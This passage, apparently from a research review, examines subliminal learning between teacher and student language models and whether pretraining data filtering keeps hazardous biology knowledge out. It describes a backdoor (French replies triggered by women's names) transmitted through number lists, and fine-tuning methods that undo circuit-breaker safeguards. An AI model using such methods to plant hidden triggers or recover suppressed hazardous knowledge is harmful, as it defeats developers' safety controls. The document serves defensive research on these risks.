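A squared length can't be negative, so on any input the student's step either has a positive component along D or is at right angles to it. It is at right angles only if D makes no difference to the outputs on that input. The same holds for a batch of inputs, since their steps add up. The argument holds even if the inputs don't resemble what the teacher learned.

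Language models usually train to match probabilities instead of minimising squared differences. For them, the squared length becomes the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, weighted by the starting model's probabilities, and this variance is also never negative. If the student trains on sampled words instead of the full probabilities, its step is the same only on average. Each sampled word gives a very noisy estimate of that step, so the student should need much more text to learn the same thing.

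Moving along D helps only if it improves the skill in question. Suppose the teacher acquired D by taking one small gradient step to reduce some loss, such as its errors on digits. D is then the direction in which that loss falls fastest, so any small step with a positive component along D also reduces the loss. Cloud and colleagues proved their theorem for this single-step case.

The two-weight network from the account of free-lunch learning behaves much the same way when a teacher's outputs replace the old memories. Suppose the teacher learns something about the input (1, 0) that raises its first weight by 1, so that D = (1, 0). The student trains only on the input (0.6, 0.8), for which the teacher's output is now 0.6 higher than the student's. The smallest weight change that closes this gap is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). The student's output for (1, 0) therefore rises by 0.36, a little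 over a third of the teacher's gain, although the student never trained on that input.

Even with this guarantee, a student can move towards its teacher overall and still get worse at a particular skill. If the teacher had learned other things as well and D were (1, −2), its output for (0.6, 0.8) would be 1 lower. The student's change would be (−0.6, −0.8), which still has a positive inner product with D. But the student's output for (1, 0) would fall by 0.6, whereas the teacher's had risen by 1.

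### Different bases and many steps

The argument assumes that the student starts from w0, that D is small, and that the student takes a single small step of plain gradient descent. Suppose instead that the student starts from other weights, v0. The gap that it tries to close on input x is then

gap ≈ [ f(x; w0) − f(x; v0) ] + J_w·D

and its step is η · J_vᵀ·gap, where J_w and J_v are the sensitivities of the two starting models. The part in square brackets reflects every difference between the two models and will usually be much larger than the part that comes from D. Even that second part loses its guarantee, because its contribution to the inner product with D is now J_v·D multiplied by J_w·D. This is no longer a square and can be negative. If the two models have different architectures, their weights don't correspond at all, and the student has no direction D to follow.

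*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives the same reason in other terms. A teacher's bias shifts its output probabilities in a way that depends on the idiosyncrasies of its weights, and a student can recover the bias from that shift only if it shares those idiosyncrasies. This account fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that shuffling the numbers in the teacher's answers destroys the effect.

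The limit to one step is more worrying, because real training takes hundreds or thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover later steps. The paper also notes that a larger D makes the teacher easier to distinguish from the starting model, so the student's first updates are clearer, but it can also reduce the share of D that the student recovers in the long run.

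At each of the later steps in the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction in which matching the spare outputs pushed the weights with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in this network of about 270,000 weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in size.

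That tiny agreement accounts for the whole effect. When the researchers removed the component that helped with digits from every training step that contained one, the students matched the spare outputs equally well, but their accuracy on digits fell from 55.28% to 10.14%. Removing it required labelled digits, so this isn't a practical defence against unwanted transmission. A milder method, which kept the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training, left accuracy at 48.97%.

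Li and colleagues argue that the agreement persists because one term in each later step keeps the squared form and accumulates, while two others average out over many steps. Those two come from drift in the sensitivities and from the teacher's other training examples. The experiments fit this account, but Li and colleagues assume the averaging out and do not prove it.

### A random function, learned from word lists

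Dubiński and colleagues in effect ran a paired test in language models, using one skill the student lacked and another it partly had. The missing skill was predicting the outputs of the random network, which turns four whole numbers into four others. By the data-processing argument, anything the student learned about that network had to come through the teacher.

The base model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. After the teacher learned the network, it extended lists of three words and answered ordinary instructions until 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers had passed the researchers' filter. The student trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities, from which the researchers also removed digits, number words, and words such as "minus".

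The table gives R² for all three random networks the researchers tried. R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that a model explains, so always predicting the average scores 0.

| Random network | Linear fit | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Second | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Third | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The researchers feature the score of 0.38, which is the best of three. The other two students scored slightly worse than the linear fit, but that is a hard standard for a student that has seen no examples of the task, and 0.21 is still far above what a student that had learned nothing would score. The students for the second and third networks also had smaller average errors than the linear fit. The experiment therefore shows transmission in all three cases, but clear evidence that the student learned the network's nonlinear behaviour comes mainly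 from the third.

The third student kept some of its ability when the researchers changed the questions. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, which the teacher's training never included, it scored 0.29. When they spelled the input numbers out as words, it scored 0.16, compared with 0.49 for the teacher. So it had learned something about the function itself, not only how to format answers.

Prompting did not reproduce this result. The researchers described the network's exact architecture to the original model in some attempts and gave it up to 128 worked examples in others. Every attempt did worse than always answering with the average.

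The student trained on sampled words learned only the answer format and had an R² of 0.00. By the first-order argument, sampled text should push the student in the same direction on average, so a much larger collection might have worked, but this experiment doesn't settle that.

### Letter counting, an ability that was already there

The other task in the pair is counting letters in lists of about a dozen unusual words. The original model got 27.3% of these questions right. The teacher trained on 39,600 examples, and the student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's filtered answers to ordinary instructions.

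The researchers ran the experiment twice. With adapters on all layers, the teacher reached 97.6% and the student 44.1%. With adapters on only the attention layers, the teacher reached 95.2% and the student 59.8%. The control student described earlier, which scored 26.6%, comes from the first run, so it is best compared with the student that scored 44.1%. That gain of about 17 points depends on the teacher's skill.

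A student built from Nemotron-3-Nano, a different base model, did not improve after training on the teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training and 9.3% for its own control, all close to the score for always giving the same answer. Direct training on the task raised the same model's score to 80.9%, so it could learn to count letters. The teacher's answers evidently contained nothing that could teach a different model to count.

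The student already had some of the skill, so it is harder to tell whether it learned something new than it was for the random network. The best system prompt the researchers tried raised the original model's accuracy to only 29.8%, which suggests that better wording could not bring the ability out. When the correct count was between 11 and 15, beyond anything in the teacher's training, the student got 11.1% of questions right and the original model got 0.1%. This looks more like a general improvement than a habit of guessing likelier numbers. But when a skill's answers can be worked out from the question itself, a gain can't show how much of the method was already in the weights.

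### A rule with an arbitrary condition

A third experiment tested whether a teacher can pass a backdoor to a student. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French whenever the prompt mentioned a woman's name and in English otherwise. These teachers then continued number sequences. The researchers dropped answers that the original model would also have given and kept the half of the rest that was most typical of the teacher, about 90,000 lists.

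After training on the teachers' probabilities for these lists, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, and never when the prompt had a man's name or no name. The rate was 20.2% for women's names that the teachers had not trained on, and 17.3% when the name appeared in an unfamiliar kind of sentence. The three students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, all far below the teachers' 95.5%.

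The students could already use French and recognise women's names, but they lacked the connection between the two, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The number lists therefore passed on a rule linking a condition to a behaviour, not just a general preference for French.

The backdoor also passed through sampled numbers alone, but the student needed 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and the share of French answers rose to 17.0% before ending at 8.5%. That experiment used a different kind of teacher and adapter, so it doesn't measure exactly how much probabilities help. The result fits the prediction that sampled text can carry the same signal with much more noise.

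The placement of the adapters mattered as much as the quantity of data. With rank-8 adapters on all layers instead of the attention layers alone, the rate of French answers never rose above 1.0%. Someone who tried only that setup would have concluded that the rule couldn't pass through number lists.

### One steering direction or more

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain what the student learns in terms of steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. On their account, a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and training on the teacher's output builds nearly the same vector into the student.

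To test this, they computed how the cat prompt changed the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning changed the student's. The directions of these two vectors grew more similar during training, while the similarity stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on lists from a teacher without the prompt. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it favour the trait without any training. Resetting the trained student's activations along that direction removed more than half of the effect.

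They got matching results when they intervened on the teacher. When they kept the cat prompt but removed the vector from the teacher's activations, the teacher's number lists passed on almost none of the cat preference. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, the lists passed on the preference.

The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. In tests of 16 animals in Qwen, students tended to acquire preferences for those whose vectors could steer the original model. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect, including raccoons and frogs, didn't transfer. The account could also explain why transfer depends on a shared base model, since a vector for the same trait has different side effects on numbers in different models. Steering Qwen towards a trait made it better at predicting number lists from a Qwen teacher with that trait, but steering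 OLMo towards the same trait made it worse at predicting them.

Preferences are easy to describe this way because the model already has a concept of cats for the vector to point to. The same team also trained students on lists from teachers steered with random vectors, which carry no recognisable trait. The students seem to have picked up these vectors too, judging by their activations and their predictions of steered text. A student can therefore copy arbitrary content from its teacher, but the rest of the network may not use it.

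Even for preferences, the vector explains only part of the effect. In Qwen, it reproduced only part of the liking for cats, and removing it left some of that liking in place. Blank and colleagues also report weaker results for Gemma and for longer training, and they don't claim that a vector fully explains subliminal learning.

Dubiński and colleagues tested the account more stringently by training a single steering vector directly on labelled examples of their two skills. On the random network, this vector did about as well as the subliminal student on ordinary questions (R² of 0.39 versus 0.38). It did worse than the student on inputs halfway between whole numbers (0.11 versus 0.29). On inputs spelled out as words, the vector did worse than always predicting the average.

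In letter counting, the vector reached 48.8%, above the all-layer student's 44.1% but below the attention-only student's 59.8%, and it produced no correct answers on questions with counts above 10. So the students had learned something broader than one vector at one layer could supply. This doesn't prove that they learned many vectors, since one vector acting at several layers, or at more positions in the text, might have done better. The one-direction account describes preferences well but is incomplete for skills.

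Whether preferences transfer also depends heavily on the details of fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a common method that scales the step for each weight separately. The first-order theorem guarantees progress only for plain gradient descent, and Adam's rescaling can break the guarantee. The theorem therefore explains why transmission is possible but doesn't reliably predict when it will be strong.

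Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and attribute the whole effect to low-rank adapters. They found that the transfer of a preference rises with the adapter's rank, peaks and then falls, and that it disappears when training adjusts all the weights. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It also depended on the system prompt. One student that acquired a preference for wolves under Qwen's standard system prompt named them in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

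"Artefact" is probably too strong as a general description, because the digit classifiers learned a great deal without low-rank adapters. But the finding does mean that when a student learns nothing from a teacher's text, the cause may be the rank, the optimiser or the test prompt, and another set-up might have worked.

### Arbitrary facts

The outputs of a random network are arbitrary but smooth. Similar inputs mostly give similar outputs, so a student that has learned the function only roughly can still be partly right. This doesn't work for isolated facts, because knowing roughly when one organisation began doesn't help the student predict when another did.

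Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether a teacher can pass on facts of this kind. They trained teachers to memorise examples with randomly assigned labels, so no label could be inferred from the others. They then trained a student on some of these examples, using the teacher's probabilities for every possible label, and tested it on the rest. A student given only the correct labels could have done no better than guess on the remaining examples, like the model that learned some random birthdays and was tested on others.

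The simplest teacher multiplies 1,600 input numbers by 1,600 weights, adds the results and chooses one of two labels according to whether the sum is positive or negative. It can memorise roughly 3,100 random examples. The student learns little about the weights from the labels alone, but if it receives the sums, each example gives it one linear equation in the 1,600 weights. With 1,600 such equations, it can solve for the weights and copy the teacher completely, including what the teacher memorised about examples the student never saw.

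The experimental results match this calculation. When the teacher had memorised about 2,000 examples and the student was trained on four fifths of them, the student labelled at least 99% of the remaining 400 or so correctly. It didn't need to share the teacher's starting weights, because the equations alone were enough to work out the teacher's weights. Larger networks followed the calculation less closely, but in some settings their students reached 100%.

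The test closest to a language model setting used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 randomly assigned labels, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Students trained on 20% of the sequences labelled 21.3% of the unseen ones correctly, compared with 52.4% for students trained on half and 65.2% for students trained on 80%. At 65.2%, a student has learned at least 5.6 of a possible 10 bits per unseen label. That information must have come from the teacher's probabilities for the examples the student saw.

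This is good evidence that a teacher can pass on arbitrary facts that it never states, but not that it can do so through unrelated text, because the student trained on the same task and on sequences from the list the teacher had memorised. Each example also came with the teacher's probabilities for all 1,000 labels. In the smaller networks, setting the lowest probabilities to zero made the students worse at the unseen examples, so a student that receives only the 32 most probable tokens may lose useful information.

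Dubiński and colleagues used unrelated text to transmit one smooth function and one arbitrary rule, and neither transferred completely. To learn hundreds of separate facts, such as dates or the properties of particular pathogens, from recipes or number lists, a student would have to pick up hundreds of unconnected associations. So far, such data has conveyed a single association about a quarter of the time.

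## What the distinction means for models trained on filtered data

A developer who filters the pretraining data wants a model that holds nothing for later training to revive. The case for filtering rests on two premises:

- The hazardous knowledge never entered the model's weights, because the filter removed the documents that contained it.
- An uninformative signal can't supply knowledge that the weights lack.

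If both hold, the kinds of training that bring back unlearned knowledge should not give a filtered model that knowledge. By the inequality derived earlier, the weights after further training can hold no more information about an arbitrary fact than the starting weights held plus what the signal added. Filtering is supposed to ensure that the starting weights hold none, and an uninformative signal adds none. An unlearned model's starting weights usually still hold a good deal of information, so its score can rise even when the signal adds nothing.

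The reasoning is sound for arbitrary facts, but whether filtering protects a real model depends on what the filter missed and where the later training data came from. Much of biology isn't arbitrary, so a model may be able to work some of it out.

### What filtering removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in two stages, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more worked instructions. Their filter searched for 6,178 terms that another language model had picked from 15,231 papers on the hazardous subjects. The strict and milder versions of the filter removed the same 8.42% of documents in the first stage, but in the second the strict version removed 9.36% and the milder one 4.96%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones trained on some of the remaining text twice. Even the most thorough filtering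 increased compute by less than 1%.

The table gives scores on WMDP's biology questions, on the two stricter versions of that test, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | All biology questions | Questions that are hard to guess from the options | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
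| Milder filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering barely reduced general knowledge, but the measured loss of hazardous knowledge depends on the format of the questions. With the options hidden, the strictly filtered model's score was indistinguishable from guessing, given that chance alone moves a score on 1,076 questions by about 1.3 points. With the options shown, it kept much of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. On the questions chosen to be hard to guess, it scored 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model.

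Some of that remainder probably comes from using ordinary biology to rule out implausible options, which a model can't do when the options are hidden. Some may come from facts that got through the filter. The test with hidden options isn't sensitive enough to settle this, since even the unfiltered model beat guessing by only 11 points.

The researchers ruled out one other explanation, that the filtered models were less used to multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the model trained with the milder filter on nearly 99,000 such questions, after removing any that contained the blocked terms. Both models gained about two points on the hard-to-guess questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

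### Encyclopedia text

For comparison, the same team added safeguards to the unfiltered model after training. They used circuit breaking, which trains small adapters to turn the model's activations on hazardous text away from their original direction while leaving those on harmless text alone. In a second version, they also trained the model to withstand deliberate disturbances of its activations. On ordinary tests, these models showed about as little hazardous knowledge as the filtered ones, and slightly less on multiple-choice questions.

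The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the hazardous knowledge returned. The filtered models' scores didn't change.

This result provides the control that the unlearning experiments on language models lacked. The articles taught the filtered models nothing measurable about the subject, so the knowledge that returned in the other models must already have been in their weights. The result also strengthens the evidence on unrelated text, which had come mostly from samples of general biology. WikiText isn't completely uninformative, because Wikipedia has articles on viruses, but it evidently contains too little about them to change the scores.

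The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unrelated text lifts suppression by repairing damage to the model's handling of ordinary text, because circuit breaking is designed to avoid such damage. The harmless text used to protect the model may have differed from encyclopedia prose, which would have left some damage, but nobody has checked.

### Training on the hazardous subject itself

A harder test is to fine-tune the filtered models on the material that the filter was meant to keep out. This signal is informative, so the models could learn the subject from it. The argument implies that they would have to learn it, whereas an unlearned model would only have to recover it.

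O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 24,453 papers about the proxy subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after training. By their count, no earlier study that used such training to extract hazardous biology knowledge from an open model with over a billion weights had gone beyond 3,000 steps. They concede that 10,000 steps is still not many, since someone able to run a hundred could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good training material to be the scarcer resource, and note that building the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

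Filtering did worse than circuit breaking in a few tests. Prompts with 16 worked examples raised the filtered models' scores more than those of the circuit-broken models. So did a method that searches for a change to a model's activations that makes it answer correctly, but only on multiple-choice questions. When the options were hidden, the filtered models resisted this method better than the other models did. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the search had found general strategies for answering multiple-choice tests.

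They also had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content and added the results to the training data, expecting this to make the filtered models harder to teach. Scores often rose instead. Thoroughly falsified biology can't teach correct answers, so they think the documents made the models better at recognizing what a biology answer looks like. A rise of a few points in a filtered model's score is therefore weak evidence that the training text contained the facts.

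Filtering offers no protection when the information is in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, and combining them worked best overall. But no model resisted being both trained on the subject and given the abstract.

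This matters for any filtered model connected to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search engine could find the page without the model's help. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but less so for material that takes skill to put together.

### The cost of relearning

Two later studies measured how much text a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to leave out biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Besides two data filters, they tested selective gradient masking, which lets the model read the biology but confines what it learns to weights that they later delete. It works as follows:

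- In each block of the network, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology.
- When the model trains on articles labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change.
- When it trains on a sample of articles labelled as something else, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- On all other articles, training proceeds as usual.
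- After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They then fine-tuned every model until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied to the finished model | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
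| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The unfiltered model's original training included about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The filtered models therefore needed roughly two thirds of that amount to catch up, although their training had already covered English and a good deal of neighbouring science. The model unlearned with RMU needed less than a tenth. The amount of training needed to relearn biology separates suppressed from absent knowledge much more clearly here than any test score could.

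Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while keeping the rest of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and the model either read them without being trained to predict them or saw placeholders instead. With placeholders, their largest models (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

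The difference was smaller for relearning. Compared with a model unlearned with RMU, the model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens to reach the unfiltered model's level on medical text. The model that had read the medical tokens without training on them needed three times as many, and the model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many.

That last figure is far below the sevenfold difference that Shilov and colleagues found for filtering whole articles. The two studies differ in subjects, data and RMU settings, so the gap has no single explanation. One likely reason is that many web pages mention medicine in passing, and a model trained on thousands of those mentions has less left to learn.

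Both studies also used small models and measured relearning by how well a model predicts text, not how well it answers questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested their largest models on two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions before any relearning, and the models trained on filtered data scored near chance. They also found that larger models need less text for relearning relative to the computing spent on pretraining. This ratio falls fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grows with model size.

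Gradient masking alone isn't enough to remove hazardous knowledge from a model that has already been pretrained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies masking to such a model to move hazardous knowledge into parts that a developer can remove. With masking alone, the parts that remained still scored 68.4% on WMDP, because masking keeps new material out of the original weights but doesn't remove what they already contain. The method therefore adds two mechanisms that help move existing knowledge out, and the combination removed hazardous knowledge most effectively.

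### What gets past a filter

The premise that the knowledge never entered the weights is a simplification. The word list that O'Brien and colleagues used caught 98% of the relevant documents in a held-out test. But the relevant documents in that test were scientific papers, rewritten versions of them, and web pages that the word list had already flagged. The test could not include a web page that discussed the subject in plain language and used fewer than two of the listed terms, so nobody knows how many such pages the models were trained on.

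Short passages can also matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 could produce some basic French after training on English documents with only scattered French phrases. A document-level filter would have had to discard all those English documents to prevent this. Rathi and Radford add that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without containing knowledge of it, and a classifier for that subject won't detect such text.

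Gradient masking works better when some material is missed. In an experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, so the model trained on them without restriction. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as it would have learned from ordinary training on 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The unlabelled Spanish had mostly changed the reserved weights even without masking. The method needs about 5% more computing to reach the same general ability.

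Even a perfect filter leaves general science in the training data, and a model can derive some answers from it, as in the earlier example of the disinfectant and the virus with a fatty envelope. The evidence on filtered models probably understates how much a model can derive. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP, and their models are weaker than the best models of the same size. A model that reasons better could derive more from the same facts.

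The argument for filtering is also stronger for some targets than for others. Other teams filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be offensive without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small share of documents. By the same reasoning, filtering should work less well against general skills, such as planning an experiment, than against particular facts.

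### A teacher trained separately

The other premise, that an uninformative signal can't supply missing knowledge, follows from the data processing inequality. It is easy to misapply, because whether a text is uninformative depends on who wrote it. Developers often fine-tune on text written by other models, and a recipe written by a model trained on virology may contain information about virology that a cook's recipe would not.

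In the test with hidden options, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% on 1,076 questions. If the questions were independent arbitrary facts, reaching that score would require about 0.045 bits of information per question, or 49 bits in all, by the formula given earlier for average scores. A large file of recipes can hold far more than that. The student may still be protected if it cannot use the information, which depends on how it is related to the teacher.

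Suppose the teacher is an unfiltered model that another company trained. Its base model differs from the student's, so the hidden route should be weak. But if its answers to general questions explain how some pathogen spreads, the student will learn this as it would from a textbook. A filter on the teacher's output can catch such passages, but it will make the same kinds of error as a filter on web pages.

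Researchers disagree about how weak the hidden route is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* treats shared starting weights as a requirement. Dubiński and colleagues could not pass letter counting to a model with a different base, which fits that view. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that preferences for animals can pass through number lists between models that share neither starting weights nor training data.

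They trained thousands of students under varied settings and counted how many came to favour the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group. They ran the experiment with two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same random starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
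| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these counts are far above chance, so a shared base isn't strictly necessary. It still makes a large difference for number lists. The median gains also exclude the many students that did no better than the controls, and the largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

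The results differed when students trained on the teacher's probabilities. Each student wrote its own continuations of ordinary web text, and the teacher supplied its next-token probabilities at every position. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

Much of this transfer may have come through the probabilities the teacher gave to the animal names themselves. A teacher that prefers bears gives "bear" a higher probability in many places, even when the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the probabilities, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, though some still passed between copies of the same model. A developer who trains a filtered model on an unfiltered teacher's probabilities could likewise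 expose it to the names of pathogens and techniques in passages that mention neither. Filtering the probabilities might prevent this, but filtering only the text wouldn't.

Preferences need only a few bits, and these experiments didn't test knowledge. The nearest evidence on knowledge comes from Lee and colleagues, who in 2025 trained models from scratch on the output of a model that had undergone unlearning. According to Rathi and Radford, the results matched those of a model trained only on harmless data. The teacher presumably still held the suppressed knowledge, and its students apparently didn't acquire it. But those students had at most 500 million weights, and a teacher's output may contain less of its knowledge when that knowledge is suppressed.

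### A teacher made from the filtered model

The riskier teacher is a copy of the filtered model that somebody has since taught the missing material. It shares the student's base, so by the first-order argument, training on its output should tend to move the student towards it, whatever the output is about.

A developer could create this situation by accident. Suppose a company filters its main model, then fine-tunes a copy on the restricted biology for vetted researchers. The specialist copy turns out to write good answers to everyday questions, and the company uses those answers to train the next public version. Every answer might pass a filter for hazardous content. (Somebody who wanted to misuse the public model and already had the material would gain nothing from this detour, since they could train the model on the material directly.)

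Gradient masking produces such a pair in a single run. Shilov and colleagues propose keeping both the complete model, for trusted users, and a version without the reserved weights, for everyone else. The two are otherwise identical, so the complete model would be an unusually close teacher for the other. The first-order argument doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes that teacher and student differ by a small change learned through gradient descent.

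The random-network experiment is the closest analogue to training on filtered data, because the base model could not have known the network. Students learned part of the network from the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text, but they learned only the answer format from sampled words. The only evidence that isolated facts can be transmitted comes from students that trained on the same kind of task.

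A teacher that has learned a filtered subject well will also have weights far from the student's. After 10,000 steps of training on biology, its weights may be too far from the base model's for the first-order argument to hold. But distance doesn't necessarily prevent transfer. Tang and colleagues passed preferences between versions of one Pythia model that were tens of thousands of pretraining steps apart, and some versions passed them to later versions better than to copies of themselves.

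An intermediate case arises when a developer trains a filtered and an unfiltered model from the same random starting weights to compare them. In the Pythia experiments, models related in roughly this way passed on preferences more strongly than unrelated models but much less strongly than identical ones. In the OLMo experiments, a shared random start made no clear difference when the training data differed.

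No known experiment has trained a filtered model on harmless-looking text from a teacher that knows the hazardous subject and then tested the model on that subject, whether the teacher was trained separately or built from the filtered model itself. A separately trained teacher would most likely produce little or no gain, provided that the text and probabilities really are free of the subject. A teacher built from the filtered model could plausibly pass on some of its knowledge through probabilities, but seems unlikely to pass on many separate facts through sampled text without enormous amounts of it.

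### Checks on a finished model

A low score is hard for a developer to interpret because it has two possible causes. The table compares the results to expect from several checks in each case, assuming that the knowledge consists mostly of facts that don't follow from one another.

| Check | Knowledge suppressed | Knowledge absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions | Low score | Low score |
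| The same questions after fine-tuning on unrelated text | Score often recovers | Score stays low |
| Fine-tuning on some of the facts, testing on the rest | The rest largely return | The rest stay near guessing |
| Text needed to match an unfiltered model | Small part of the original amount | Large part of the original amount |
| Questions with the answer in the prompt | Model may still fail | Model answers well |

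If hazardous knowledge returns after a model trains on encyclopedia articles that taught a filtered model none of it, the model already had that knowledge. If nothing returns, the result is inconclusive, because the training may have been too short or of the wrong kind. A developer who claims the knowledge is absent therefore has to combine several checks with records of the training data. Passing jailbreak tests alone is not evidence of absence, since models with circuit breaking pass many of those tests but lose their protection after some training on Wikipedia.

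In the last row of the table, failure to use an answer in plain view counts as a safety advantage, but it is also a sign that something is interfering with the model's processing of the subject. A filtered model that has also gone through circuit breaking would fail this check too, so the check is best run before adding such safeguards.

Comparing how much training models need to relearn something requires an unfiltered model of the same kind, which is expensive to train. O'Brien and colleagues spent $476,000 on computing to pretrain their models, which are small. A developer who can't afford a full-sized pair could train a smaller pair, as Shilov and colleagues did, and use it to estimate how much the filter removes.

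### Keeping track of who wrote the data

If only the pretraining data is filtered, later training signals, such as instruction data, synthetic exercises and a teacher model's output probabilities, can introduce the missing material. Applying the same filter to later data removes passages that openly discuss the subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this even for the multiple-choice questions they used to train models on the test format.

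Content filtering can't be relied on to prevent hidden transmission, as the random-network experiment showed. The only reliable protection is to know which model wrote each batch of data, what that model was trained on, and whether it shares a base model with the model being trained. Text from an unmodified copy of the filtered model doesn't carry this risk.

If a developer does need a more knowledgeable teacher, the evidence favours a teacher with a different base model over a specialist descended from the filtered model, and training on the teacher's sampled text over training on its probabilities, though neither choice is a guarantee. A developer can test the choice with the control from the subliminal learning experiments, a second copy of the student trained on an unmodified model's text. One negative result wouldn't be conclusive, because Tang and colleagues found that a model that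 teaches one student poorly may teach another well.
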